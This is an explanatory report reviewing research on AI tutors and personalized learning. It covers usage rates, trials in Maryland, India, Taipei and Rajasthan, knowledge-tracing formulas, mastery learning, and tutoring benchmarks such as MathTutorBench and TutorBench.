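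Suppose a company tells schools that students who use its math program for 30 minutes a week gain 0.30 SD. If 5 percent of students use it that much and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across the school is 5 percent of 0.30, or 0.015 SD. That would move an average student up by less than one percentile. The school would also have paid for 20 licenses for every student who benefited.

Even the 0.30 SD may partly reflect how keen those students were. Low use therefore makes a company's results hard to interpret, because it leaves the whole school with a much smaller benefit than regular users get and makes the benefit to regular users hard to measure.

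In the Goblins study in Arizona, students who solved at least two problems a week had a 0.11 SD advantage, but this is only a correlation. Barshay reports that Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial.

About half of the 6,000 middle schoolers in the study did at least two problems a week on Goblins, but only 6 percent used it for at least 30 minutes a week, a more common recommendation for educational software. Whether Goblins largely solved the 5 percent problem or did not solve it at all depends on the threshold. The two-problem threshold would be the right choice if doing two problems a week raises scores by 0.11 SD, but a correlation cannot establish that it does.

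The study offers some ideas about how to get more students to use an AI tutor. Teachers assigned the problems and could upload their own. Students could talk aloud with a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish and six other languages. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the study, suspects speech is why Goblins reached some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. His explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare versions with and without speech.

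### What close supervision can do

Schools can get students to practice much more by assigning someone to make sure they do. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 government boarding schools for middle school students in Uttar Pradesh, India, all with access to Khan Academy. Schools chosen at random also got a full-time computer lab supervisor.

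The supervisors' only duties were to keep the internet working, set up student accounts, protect the weekly practice time, watch over the sessions, track students' progress and work with teachers to choose the content. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and over 31 weeks math scores rose by 0.45 standard deviations, according to Khan. That gain would move an average student to the 67th percentile.

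Extra minutes don't fully explain a gain of this size. Forty more minutes a week for 31 weeks is about 21 hours, so students gained roughly 0.02 SD per hour, compared with about 0.007 in Tennessee. The supervisors may have made the practice more productive, or the lessons it replaced may have been weaker than those in Tennessee. The tests also differed. A US district should not expect the same gain just from adding minutes.

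The trial tested a better way to use Khan Academy's practice software, which existed long before Khanmigo, and the researchers credit the gain to organization, not technology. It still matters for AI tutors because it shows how much a school can lose by buying software without planning how to use it. But the supervisors' wages would be much higher in the United States, where software appeals to schools largely because of its low price.

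Stanford's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement "but not achievement". That is accurate for the two reading trials, where helpers raised use to about 3 and 10 minutes a week. The Indian result is a reason not to treat this as a general rule, since supervision there raised the use of ordinary software to 47 minutes and was accompanied by a large gain in scores.

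### Lower grades at Maryland

One trial appears to show serious harm, although low use should at worst waste money. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a test of a study assistant that the University of Maryland built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant answered questions using each course's materials. The trial ran in fall 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from science to the humanities. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer the assistant.

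| Outcome | Effect of offering the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final grades, sections of the same course only | −0.37 SD |
| Final grades, all courses | −0.29 SD |
| Views of course web pages, same course only | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course website, same course only | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online activities, same course only | −0.90 SD |

A loss of 0.37 SD would move an average student down to the 36th percentile. The estimated loss for all courses would move the student to the 39th, but it is not statistically significant at the five percent level. The estimated losses in grades were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

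Liu led this study as well as the one on Goblins. The October 2026 version of the Maryland paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, suggests that an AI tutor "may displace engagement with existing learning activities". Some displacement is harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for an exam date doesn't need to open the course page. But the participation measure counts quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, and students who skip those probably learn less.

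How students used the assistant also gives some reason for concern. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. But students chose whether to use the assistant, so other differences between users and nonusers could explain this.

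### Can a tool that few students opened lower everyone's grades?

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the main findings are implausible because so few students used the assistant. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those used it for a single session. Most use was in one or two science and math courses.

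A simple calculation supports this objection. If the assistant harmed only the 15 percent of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or 1.9 SD, to lower the average across all students by 0.29 SD. That loss would be about as large as Bloom's two-sigma gain, even though many of these students opened the chatbot only once. Participation fell about as much across all courses as in the matched ones, so by the same reasoning users' participation would have fallen by around 6 SD, which is implausible.

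Any real effect must therefore have reached students who never used the assistant. Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI at the university. Students could use other chatbots, and an official assistant may have made them feel freer to do so. Instructors who had the assistant may have answered fewer questions themselves or set fewer online activities. These possible explanations concern the effects of announcing a chatbot rather than of being tutored by one.

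The other possibility is that the instructors differed. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and it randomly assigned the instructors. If a few instructors in the AI group happened to grade strictly or give few online quizzes, that group's grades and participation would look lower even if the assistant had no effect. Matching instructors who teach the same course removes differences between subjects but not differences in how the instructors teach and grade. It also leaves fewer instructors in the comparison that produced the clearest result.

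Course grades are a poor outcome measure for this kind of trial. Instructors set them knowing whether their class has the assistant, and one instructor's A may represent less learning than another's B. Many courses also give credit for online participation, so a drop in participation could lower grades even if students learned just as much. A common exam, graded by people who did not know which students had the assistant, would be much more convincing.

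Instructors could set the assistant to guide students toward an answer, but according to Bartanen, only two had it in that mode at the end of term. In the other instructors' courses it answered questions directly, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the hint-giving tutors that did better in earlier experiments.

Bartanen says readers could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low use alone. The findings on grades do deserve to be dismissed as evidence about AI tutoring, but the low use is itself an important result. The university made the assistant available at all hours, connected it to the course materials and gave instructors weekly statistics on its use, and 85 percent of students ignored it. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Provost Jennifer King Rice, who had asked for the study, as saying, "We don’t have clear findings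 from the study." The university has held off on offering the assistant to everyone.

Another university trial, published a month later, found a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 47 courses taught by 42 instructors between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers assigned 26 of the courses to use AI and 21 to go without it. Instructors designed the AI for their own courses, while most instructors at Maryland left a ready-made chatbot on its default setting. Instructors who build an activity around AI are more likely to make sure students use it, which may be one reason for the better result.

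## Which kinds of personalization improve learning?

Adapting lessons to what a student already knows has the strongest evidence of any kind of personalization. It helps most when students are new to a subject or far behind their class, and may do little for other students. In studies that changed nothing else, the average gains were only 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations. Giving beginners more guidance than experts and explaining students' mistakes also seem to help. Lessons built around a student's interests or choices have less evidence behind them.

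In the most informative trials, all students use the same software, and researchers turn one feature on for half of them. Few such trials exist, and their results are usually much less impressive than those from trials of whole products.

### Estimating what a student knows

A program that adapts to students' knowledge first has to estimate it. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It assumes that a student has either learned a skill or not, and keeps a running estimate of the probability that the student has learned it.

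The program needs three other numbers. The slip rate is the chance that a student who knows the skill gets a question wrong, and the guess rate is the chance that a student who doesn't know it gets the question right. The learning rate is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it while working on the question.

After each correct answer, the program updates its estimate in two steps:

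revised P = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

new P = revised P + (1 − revised P) × learning rate

The first formula compares two explanations of the correct answer, knowledge and a lucky guess. The second accounts for the chance that the student has just learned the skill. For a wrong answer, the program uses the first formula with slip in place of (1 − slip) and (1 − guess) in place of guess.

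Suppose P starts at 0.30, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10. If the student answers correctly, the first formula gives 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the second raises this to 0.69. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. Programs often treat 0.95 as mastery, so this student would move on to another skill. If the third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.63, and the student would have needed two more correct answers to reach mastery.

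The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. With true-or-false questions, where the guess rate is 0.50, the same student would need six correct answers in a row instead of three. A program that used a guess rate of 0.20 for such questions would let many students move on too early.

### How the Taipei system chose problems

Chung and colleagues' trial in Taipei is the best test so far of adaptive sequencing alongside a chatbot. It compared a fixed order of practice problems with an adaptive one, and both groups had a chatbot that withheld answers until students had made a real effort. The students took an optional five-month Python course with recorded lectures and ten homework modules, and could earn a certificate to use in college applications.

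Each module had 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty, and homework usually required 15 of them. The fixed order ran from easy to hard, and both groups had to solve at least two problems at each of the three higher levels.

Ordinary knowledge tracing, which counts only right and wrong answers, does not suit programming. Students' code rarely works the first time, often because of a typo, so this method would make it look as if nobody was learning. Chung and colleagues instead used a language model to count the serious attempts among students' successive versions of their code, ignoring changes such as extra spaces. The model also rated students' conversations with the chatbot, giving higher marks for asking what a line of code does than for asking for the answer.

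The system used this information to estimate how much effort a topic still required of the student. It assumed that effort falls with practice toward a minimum:

new effort = minimum + (old effort − minimum) × e^(−step)

The step is larger for fast learners and for harder problems. If the required effort starts at 10, with a minimum of 2 and a step of 0.5, it falls to 6.9 after one problem and to 4.9 after a second.

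The software could not observe a student's starting point, minimum or learning speed, so it kept a list of possible combinations, based on earlier students, and gave each a probability. If a student solved a problem in far fewer attempts than a "slow learner" combination predicted, that combination became less likely. Before each problem, the software simulated many sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the most promising one. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students either stayed at the same difficulty level or moved up.

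The students' chats may have added little to this process. Chung and colleagues tested how well the system could tell fast learners from slow ones in data from an earlier pilot. Adding the language model's ratings and counts raised the number of correct classifications from 71 to 73 out of 102, though a broader measure of accuracy improved more. In simulations, using the ratings and counts for the initial estimate raised the system's average score from 0.935 to 0.942. A system with perfect knowledge of the student would have scored 0.982.

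Counting only serious attempts seems more useful than counting all attempts. The number of serious attempts explained 14 percent of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8 percent for the total number of attempts.

### What the Taipei trial found

Students took the final exam on paper, with no digital devices. The fixed-order group averaged about 32 points out of 100. The adaptive group scored about 3.5 points higher, a gain of 0.15 SD (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28).

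| Students | Gain from the adaptive order |
|---|---|
| All 770 in the main analysis | 0.15 SD |
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD |
| Students with some Python experience | 0.008 SD |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD |
| Main sample plus 154 final-year students | about 0.115 SD |

Beginners gained most, but the difference between them and experienced students was not quite statistically significant at the five percent level. The difference between types of school was far from significant. A larger gain for beginners would make sense, since a fixed order is likely to suit them least.

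The main result also depends on who was included. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, Chung and colleagues excluded 94 who did not take the exam and 29 from one classroom who were flagged for cheating, as they had said in advance. They also excluded 154 final-year students, which was not in their plan. These students took a faster course and were about halfway through it when the adaptive software started working.

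That is a good reason to expect a smaller effect on these students. When Chung and colleagues include them, the estimated gain falls to about 0.115 SD and is no longer significant at the five percent level. The lower estimate may be the better guide for a school system, because software delays are common, but the higher one is a fairer estimate of what the method can do when it works. The exclusions did not obviously favor either group, since each lost about 26 percent of its students.

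### More practice or better practice?

The adaptive group spent longer on each problem but did not solve more of them. According to The Hechinger Report, they practiced for about an hour per module, while the other group practiced for half an hour or less. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the gains were "essentially free" because they required no extra teaching, though they did take several more hours of the students' time.

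Chung and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain came from this extra effort. They measured how much the adaptive order increased practice time and how strongly practice time predicted exam scores. Extra time accounted for about 0.19 SD and extra attempts, in a separate analysis, for about 0.15 SD. Either would explain the entire gain. But nobody randomly assigned students to practice longer, so Chung and colleagues don't treat the analysis as proof that extra practice caused the gain.

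The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, so some of the benefit may have come from difficulty rather than personalization. In the simulations, the system gave slow and fast learners almost the same average difficulty, 2.68 and 2.76 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.80 for the fixed order. Perhaps a harder fixed order would have worked as well for everyone.

Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using the pilot, where difficulty varied at random and harder problems had no significant effect on exam scores. But that analysis had only 28 students, and its estimate was positive and very uncertain, so it can't rule the explanation out. A better test would give some students a sequence the software had chosen for someone else, so that the average difficulty would be the same and only the fit to the student would differ.

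Earlier trials of adaptive sequencing give mixed results. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons, of which 14 found a significant benefit, 12 found none, and five had mixed results or found a benefit only for some students or outcomes. Many of the successes are weak evidence for sequencing, because the adaptive group also got other help or the control group got problems in random order. Eight of the 31 used test scores to compare adaptive sequencing with an order chosen by an expert or a simple rule, though one of these also used random order. Five of the eight found no significant benefit.

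Most of those five had fewer than 100 students, while a simple trial needs about 1,400 to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 SD, so they don't contradict the Taipei result. But a sensible order from easy to hard already works well, and studies have rarely shown that software improves on it.

### Teaching at the right level

Choosing the right problem within a module matters less if the whole module is too hard. In many poor countries, teachers follow a textbook that most of the class cannot understand. "Teaching at the right level" means giving students material they are ready for, even if it belongs to an earlier grade.

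Schools can match teaching to students' levels without computers. In a randomized trial in 121 Kenyan primary schools, Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer (2011) tested sorting first graders into two classes by their earlier scores. After 18 months, students in the sorted schools scored 0.14 SD higher than those in schools with mixed classes. Weaker students gained too, probably because teachers could adjust their lessons. But sorting can be controversial, and students in a sorted class still have different gaps in their knowledge.

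Software can set a different level for every child. Mindspark, an Indian program with more than 45,000 questions, starts with a diagnostic test and then adjusts the material after each activity. It also analyzes students' mistakes for patterns. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) tested it at after-school centers in Delhi, where a lottery decided who got free places. In four and a half months, lottery winners gained 0.37 SD in math and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

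Many students clearly needed easier material. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Muralidharan and colleagues report that the average sixth grader was about two and a half grades behind in math, and the average ninth grader about four and a half. Students in the same grade were typically spread over five or six levels. Among students without a place in the program, the weakest third made almost no progress during the study.

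But the centers offered much more than personalized software. Students could attend for 90 minutes a day, six days a week, and spent half of that time in small groups with a teaching assistant. Muralidharan and colleagues think the software was responsible for most of the gain, because another after-school program in Delhi offered group tutoring without software and had no effect. This inference is reasonable, but the two programs may have differed in other ways.

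A later trial avoided the problem of extra time by using Mindspark in place of a quarter to half of the normal math and Hindi lessons. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) compared 40 public schools in Rajasthan that used the software with 40 that did not. After 18 months, students in the Mindspark schools were ahead by 0.22 SD in math and 0.20 SD in Hindi. The math gain would move an average student from the 50th to the 59th percentile. Weak and strong students gained about equally.

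This is stronger evidence for using Mindspark in schools, though it may have been easier to introduce in these schools than in others. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* notes that schools of this type tend to have better infrastructure than stand-alone public primary schools. Each school in the trial also got a computer lab with its own assistant. In the third year, when three or four schools had to share an assistant, students used the software less and gained less.

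Scores on the schools' own exams did not improve. Those exams cover grade-level material, while many students were working on skills from several grades earlier. A student who learns fractions two years late has made progress but may still fail an algebra exam. Parents and schools that judge an AI tutor by exam grades could miss this progress. Students who need to pass this year's exam may also need help with its content.

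### Is the level what matters?

One trial tested matching material to each student's level separately from the rest of Mindspark. In *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, de Barros and Ganimian (2023) randomly assigned 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8 in Rajasthan to use one of two versions of Mindspark for nine months. One version gave students only material for their own grade, and the other gave them material at their individual level.

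On average, students with material at their own level scored 0.05 SD higher (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.13), so the difference could be due to chance. Among students who started in the lowest quarter of their grade, the gain was 0.22 SD. If both estimates are right, the other three-quarters gained nothing on average.

This result is disappointing because many people regard personalization as the main point of the software. Most of the students were several grades behind, so the software had plenty to adapt to. Mindspark's benefits may come more from the good questions, instant feedback and regular practice that both groups got than from its personalization.

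The schools, however, selected students by an entrance exam, so their students were probably closer in level than those in ordinary public schools, and the teaching may have been better. De Barros and Ganimian expect a larger average effect elsewhere. Their results are also less certain than one would expect from the number of students, because only 71 percent took the final test, and the gain for the lowest quarter was significant only at the ten percent level after adjusting for the number of effects tested.

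The benefit of personalization also depends on the quality of ordinary teaching. De Barros and Ganimian describe another Indian program that produced sizable gains in public schools but none in a well-run network of schools. Software that finds and fills gaps in a student's knowledge helps less when the teacher already does this.

### Mastery learning

Mastery learning adapts the amount of time and correction to each student. Bloom's students found a gain of more than 1 SD from it. Other studies are less encouraging, and their results depend on the test:

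| Evidence on mastery learning | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tests written by teachers or researchers | about 0.50 SD |
| Standardized tests | 0.08 SD |
| Less able students | 0.61 SD |
| More able students | 0.40 SD |

According to Nintil, a 1990 meta-analysis of 108 studies of mastery learning programs by James Kulik and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in effects between less and more able students. Programs that required scores above 90 percent tended to do better than those with lower standards. Robert Slavin's stricter 1987 review found effects close to zero.

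The gain on narrow tests is still useful. Learning a unit well is worthwhile if students will need the material in the next one, even if their standardized scores barely change. In medical training, where the skills taught are often the ones that matter, a 2013 review of 82 studies found gains of 1.29 SD in skills and 0.73 SD in patient outcomes, though results varied widely between studies.

Under a mastery rule, students who work on one topic until they pass have less time for others, unless the school provides more. And as the NUMI experiment found, passing during practice does not guarantee a better score a week later. A program could test students again after a few days before it counts a skill as learned.

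### Do some students learn faster?

In 2023, Ken Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University challenged the common assumption that students need personalized lessons because some learn much faster than others. They analyzed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in 27 datasets, ranging from elementary school math to college courses.

Koedinger's team found that students began with very different levels of knowledge but improved at similar rates with each attempt. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80 percent accuracy on a typical skill, while one at the 75th percentile needed about four. When the team compared students by learning rate instead, the slower student needed about eight attempts and the faster one about seven.

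Other datasets show the same pattern. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found it among more than 15,000 students who used software from Carnegie Learning, their employer. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of chemistry courses at two-year colleges, found that students' preparation in math affected where they started but had almost no effect on how fast they learned.

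If this finding is right, it weakens the case for elaborate personalization, because students who learn at about the same rate from the same exercises may not need different kinds of explanation. But it supports adapting the amount of practice. If a teacher assigned everyone eight problems, a student who needed four would waste time and one who needed 13 would fall behind.

The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* says the research offers hope that "anyone can learn anything they want" with good exercises and effort. The data don't support so broad a claim. Koedinger points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner* that all the datasets came from systems with favorable conditions, where students answered questions and got immediate feedback. Students may differ much more when they learn from a lecture or a book. The data also come from people who were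 practicing, and one of the main ways students differ is in how much they practice.

The similarity in learning rates may also be partly due to the statistical analysis. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) repeated the Koedinger team's analysis on 26 of the datasets and got nearly the same results. Then they counted only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the variation in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent, while the variation in initial knowledge barely changed.

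This probably happened because people tend to improve quickly at first and then level off. The model fits a straight line to each student's progress. A line through 100 attempts includes a long stretch with little improvement, so it makes fast and slow learners look more alike. A few long runs of practice can also dominate the data. In one dataset, only 16 percent of sequences had more than ten attempts, but those sequences contained 80 percent of all attempts.

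Lee and colleagues do not claim to know how much learning speed truly varies. Students who struggle often get more practice, and software moves successful students on, so any choice of which attempts to analyze could distort the result. Koedinger originally estimated that faster learners gain about one percentage point more accuracy per attempt than slower learners. If the real difference is twice that, it could add up to about 20 points over ten attempts, as large as the typical difference in initial accuracy. A tutor should therefore allow for differences in speed, but the evidence that students differ in what they already know is much stronger.

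### More help for beginners, less for experts

Prior knowledge also affects how much guidance a student needs. A beginner in algebra may learn more from studying a solved equation than from trying to solve one. For a student who already knows the method, reading the solution wastes time and can interfere with learning. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 studies in *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity*. Students with little prior knowledge learned about 0.5 SD more with a lot of help than with little, while those with more prior knowledge learned about 0.4 SD more with little help. Research on learning styles has mostly failed to find this kind of crossover.

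A tutor could apply this by showing a beginner a full solution, then leaving out one step at a time as the student improves. A school that does this may not gain 0.4 or 0.5 SD, because those figures compare the right amount of help with the wrong amount, and most teachers already give beginners more help. The studies also tend to be short and to test exactly what they taught. Still, the effect is a good reason not to give every student the same hints, and not to make a chatbot withhold explanations from everyone, since a beginner who doesn't know how to start may need an explanation before a question.

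### Feedback on mistakes

Feedback works better when it includes an explanation. In a 2015 meta-analysis of feedback from computers, Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues found that telling students whether they were right or wrong had an average effect of 0.05 SD. Giving the correct answer had an effect of 0.32 SD, and giving an explanation 0.49 SD.

However, an explanation need not be personal. Many of the programs in these studies did something like showing the same worked solution to everyone who got a question wrong. The difference between 0.05 and 0.49 SD therefore shows the value of explaining, and only part of it could come from identifying a student's particular mistake. Step-by-step feedback in older tutoring software is better evidence that identifying the mistake helps, but few experiments compared it directly with feedback on answers.

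Developers also have to decide what a student should do after the feedback. Khan Academy, ASSISTments and other programs offer different ways to retry a problem or practice a similar one. According to *When the Finish Line Moves*, immediate feedback and retries can support learning, but researchers know less about how the different designs compare. The designs would be fairly easy to test, since a program can randomly assign thousands of students to different ones.

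### Interests and choice

A chatbot can easily change the topic of a problem to suit a student. It can turn a question about the cost of tickets into one about soccer or video games that uses the same equation. Candace Walkington tested this kind of personalization in 2013 with 145 ninth graders who used Cognitive Tutor's algebra course. For one unit, some students got story problems based on their interests, while others got the usual ones.

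Students given the personalized problems solved them faster and more accurately, and were especially better at turning a story into an equation. They kept some of this advantage in a later unit with ordinary problems, so the familiar topics seem to have helped them learn as well as made the work easier. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one unit of one course. Much of the benefit could fade if every problem is about soccer, or if the chatbot adds details that distract from the math.

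Letting students choose their own work is another form of personalization. Richard Atkinson compared it with adaptive sequencing in a 1972 experiment on German vocabulary. Some learners chose which words to practice, some got words in random order, and others got words a computer chose using a model of their memory. A week later, learners remembered 38 percent of the words after random practice, 58 percent after choosing for themselves, and 79 percent after practicing with the computer's best strategy.

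Letting students choose was therefore much better than chance, but worse than a good program. Vocabulary suits this kind of program because each word is a separate item, and the program can easily test whether a student remembers it. A computer may have less of an advantage in essay writing or history. Choice may also be worth offering to motivate students, who could, for example, pick the topic of a story while the program sets its difficulty.

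### Personalizing a whole school

Some schools have tried to combine many kinds of personalization, including individual learning plans, flexible schedules, adaptive software and progress based on mastery. RAND evaluated such schools for the Gates Foundation. In a 2015 report on 62 schools, RAND found gains of 0.27 SD in math and 0.19 SD in reading over two years. In a 2017 report on another group of schools, it found gains of about 0.09 SD in math and 0.07 SD in reading over one year, but the reading gain was not statistically significant.

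Neither study was randomized. RAND compared students with similar students in other schools, but schools that volunteer for an ambitious program may have better leaders or more motivated families. The schools also differed in which practices they adopted, and many had trouble carrying out all of them. The studies give some reason to think that personalized schools can do well, but a principal can't use them to decide whether to pay for the software, the learning plans or the new timetable.

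### Do language models adapt to a student's knowledge?

To personalize its help, an AI tutor must work out what the student doesn't understand. A chatbot's answers can seem personal because they respond to the student's own question, but as Chung told The Hechinger Report, "Students usually don't know what they don't know." A student who misunderstands fractions may ask only about the algebra problem that depends on them.

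Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou tested whether language models adapt their tutoring to the student in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025). They took 75 real situations from an intelligent tutoring system and asked three models what the tutor should do next. Then they removed information from the prompts, such as the student's mistakes or the skills involved, and measured how much the responses changed. If a model gives nearly the same advice whether or not the prompt includes a student's mistake, it isn't adapting to that mistake.

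Even the best model adapted only slightly. Llama 3 70B responded measurably to students' mistakes, while GPT-4o followed instructions reliably but tended to give feedback that was too direct. These models are far behind those of late 2026, which may do much better. The test also measured only whether responses changed, not whether the changes would help anyone learn. But it is an easy way to check a claim of personalization, and a company could repeat it with each new model.

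In a related 2025 test within the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues randomly gave students one of three versions of the chatbot. One encouraged students to discover ideas and explain their reasoning, another used structured repetition, and the third acted like a study partner. Exam scores did not differ significantly between the versions. The conversational style may therefore matter less than the choice of practice problems, though the trial could have missed small differences and did not match each style to the students it might suit best.

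The language model in Taipei did less than most AI tutors. It interpreted students' work, while a separate program kept a record of what they knew and chose the next problem. This may be a better design than leaving everything to the chatbot, because developers can check the record against later answers. But no one has shown that students learn more from this combination than from a current chatbot that has the same record of their work. Eedi's trial of AI tutors with and without information about students' past work should measure the value of that information more directly.

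### The evidence compared

The effects below come from different tests and comparison groups, so you can't use them to rank the methods. The last column is a judgment of how likely each kind of personalization is to help in an ordinary school.

| Kind of personalization | Main evidence | Size | Confidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive order of problems | Chung and colleagues | 0.15 SD, or about 0.115 SD with final-year students | Moderate for beginners, low for others |
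| Software set to the student's level | de Barros and Ganimian | 0.05 SD on average, 0.22 SD for the lowest quarter | Moderate for students far behind, low for others |
| Mindspark as a whole, in school hours | Muralidharan and Singh | 0.22 SD in math | High in similar Indian schools |
| Classes grouped by level | Duflo and colleagues | 0.14 SD | Moderate where levels vary widely |
| Mastery learning | Kulik and colleagues, in Nintil | About 0.50 SD on narrow tests, 0.08 SD on standardized tests | High for the material taught, low for broad tests |
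| More guidance for beginners, less for experts | Tetzlaff and colleagues | 0.4 to 0.5 SD between the right and wrong amount of help | Moderate |
| Explanations after mistakes | Van der Kleij and colleagues | 0.49 SD, compared with 0.05 SD for "right" or "wrong" | High for explaining, moderate for tailoring it |
| Problems based on interests | Walkington | Faster and more accurate work in one algebra course | Low to moderate |
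| Student choice of practice | Atkinson | 58 percent recall, compared with 79 percent for the best adaptive program | Low |
| Whole-school personalization | RAND | 0.07 to 0.27 SD, not randomized | Low |
| Matching to learning styles | 2024 meta-analysis | 0.31 SD, but rarely with a crossover | Very low |

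## What can be tested before any student uses a tutor?

Before any student uses an AI tutor, its developers can measure how often it makes mistakes, gives answers away or overlooks a misconception, but not yet how much students will learn from it. In the largest study that allows a comparison, experts clearly preferred some AI tutors' lesson plans to others', but the study detected no difference in how much students learned.

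Developers can set the tutor standard tasks, ask experts to read its messages, or have another language model play the student.

### What a teaching benchmark contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets developers compare models. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for math tutoring. In its simplest task, the model solves a word problem. In others, it decides whether a student's solution is right or finds the first wrong step. In the tasks closest to real tutoring, it reads a conversation with a student who has made a mistake and writes the teacher's next message.

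That message can't be marked with an answer key, so Macina and colleagues trained a small language model to score it. Its training examples were mostly pairs of replies in which a guiding question or hint ranked above a reply that gave away the solution. They tested the model on 482 replies by novice tutors, each paired with an expert teacher's improved version. It rated the expert's version higher 84 percent of the time, while general-purpose models given the same job did so less than 70 percent of the time. An AI tutor's score is the share of its replies that the scoring model rates above a human teacher's.

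*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, tests models on 1,490 items in six subjects, from biology to calculus. More than half the items include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. Experts wrote an ideal reply and a checklist of 3 to 39 criteria for each item, and a language model checks the tutor's reply against the checklist. The best model scored 55.65 percent in 2025. In late April 2026, Muse Spark led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 68.55 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro had 56.62 percent. Newer models may well do better.

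Srinivasa and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of five models scored below 50 percent on it. These low scores therefore show which models cope best with hard cases, but they don't measure how often a tutor would fail an ordinary student.

Google had education experts evaluate its LearnLM model by playing students and then comparing two tutors on seven-point scales, with questions such as "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" (*LearnLM*, 2024). The experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro.

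For *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), 189 educators played students in conversations with pairs of models, and 206 experts read the conversations. The experts strongly preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the educators ranked it level with a version of ChatGPT for supporting their learning goals. A tutor can apparently look better to someone reading a conversation than to someone taking part in it.

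### Solving a problem and teaching it

A model that is good at math may be bad at teaching it, because the quickest way to be correct is to give the full answer. MathTutorBench shows how far apart the two skills can be:

| Model | Problems solved | Replies preferred to the teacher's | The same, in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
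| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM (7B) | 73% | 39% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 60% | 64% | 45% |

The best evidence is the comparison between Qwen2.5-Math and SocraticLM, because SocraticLM is the same model after further training as a tutor. The training made the model's replies much better but its math worse. The model also became far less reliable at judging whether a student's solution was correct.

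Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the table, matched LearnLM's tutoring score on short conversations, although it solved only 60 percent of the problems. When a student in the conversation had proposed a wrong answer, it found the right one just 13 percent of the time. A tutor can apparently score well by asking questions that sound good, even when it can't solve the problem. A school should therefore check both the tutoring score and the problem-solving score.

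A model may also teach poorly partly because of its instructions. When Macina and colleagues told GPT-4o to nudge students and ask guiding questions, its score on short conversations rose from 50 to 82 percent. Most of the other models improved little or got worse. A benchmark result for the underlying model may therefore be weak evidence of how well a product with its own instructions teaches.

*CSTutorBench* (2026) found a similar gap between skills in newer small models that tutored middle school students in programming. A 30-billion-parameter model specialized in coding scored 52 percent, while one with 8 billion parameters scored 77 percent. Gemma 4 31B came first with 89 percent. The benchmark has only 17 questions, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

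### What experts find in transcripts

Experts can also read the replies a tutor gave to test students or during a pilot. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, used eight questions to judge feedback on students' code. The questions include whether the tutor noticed a real mistake, pointed to the right place, revealed the answer and made clear what to do next.

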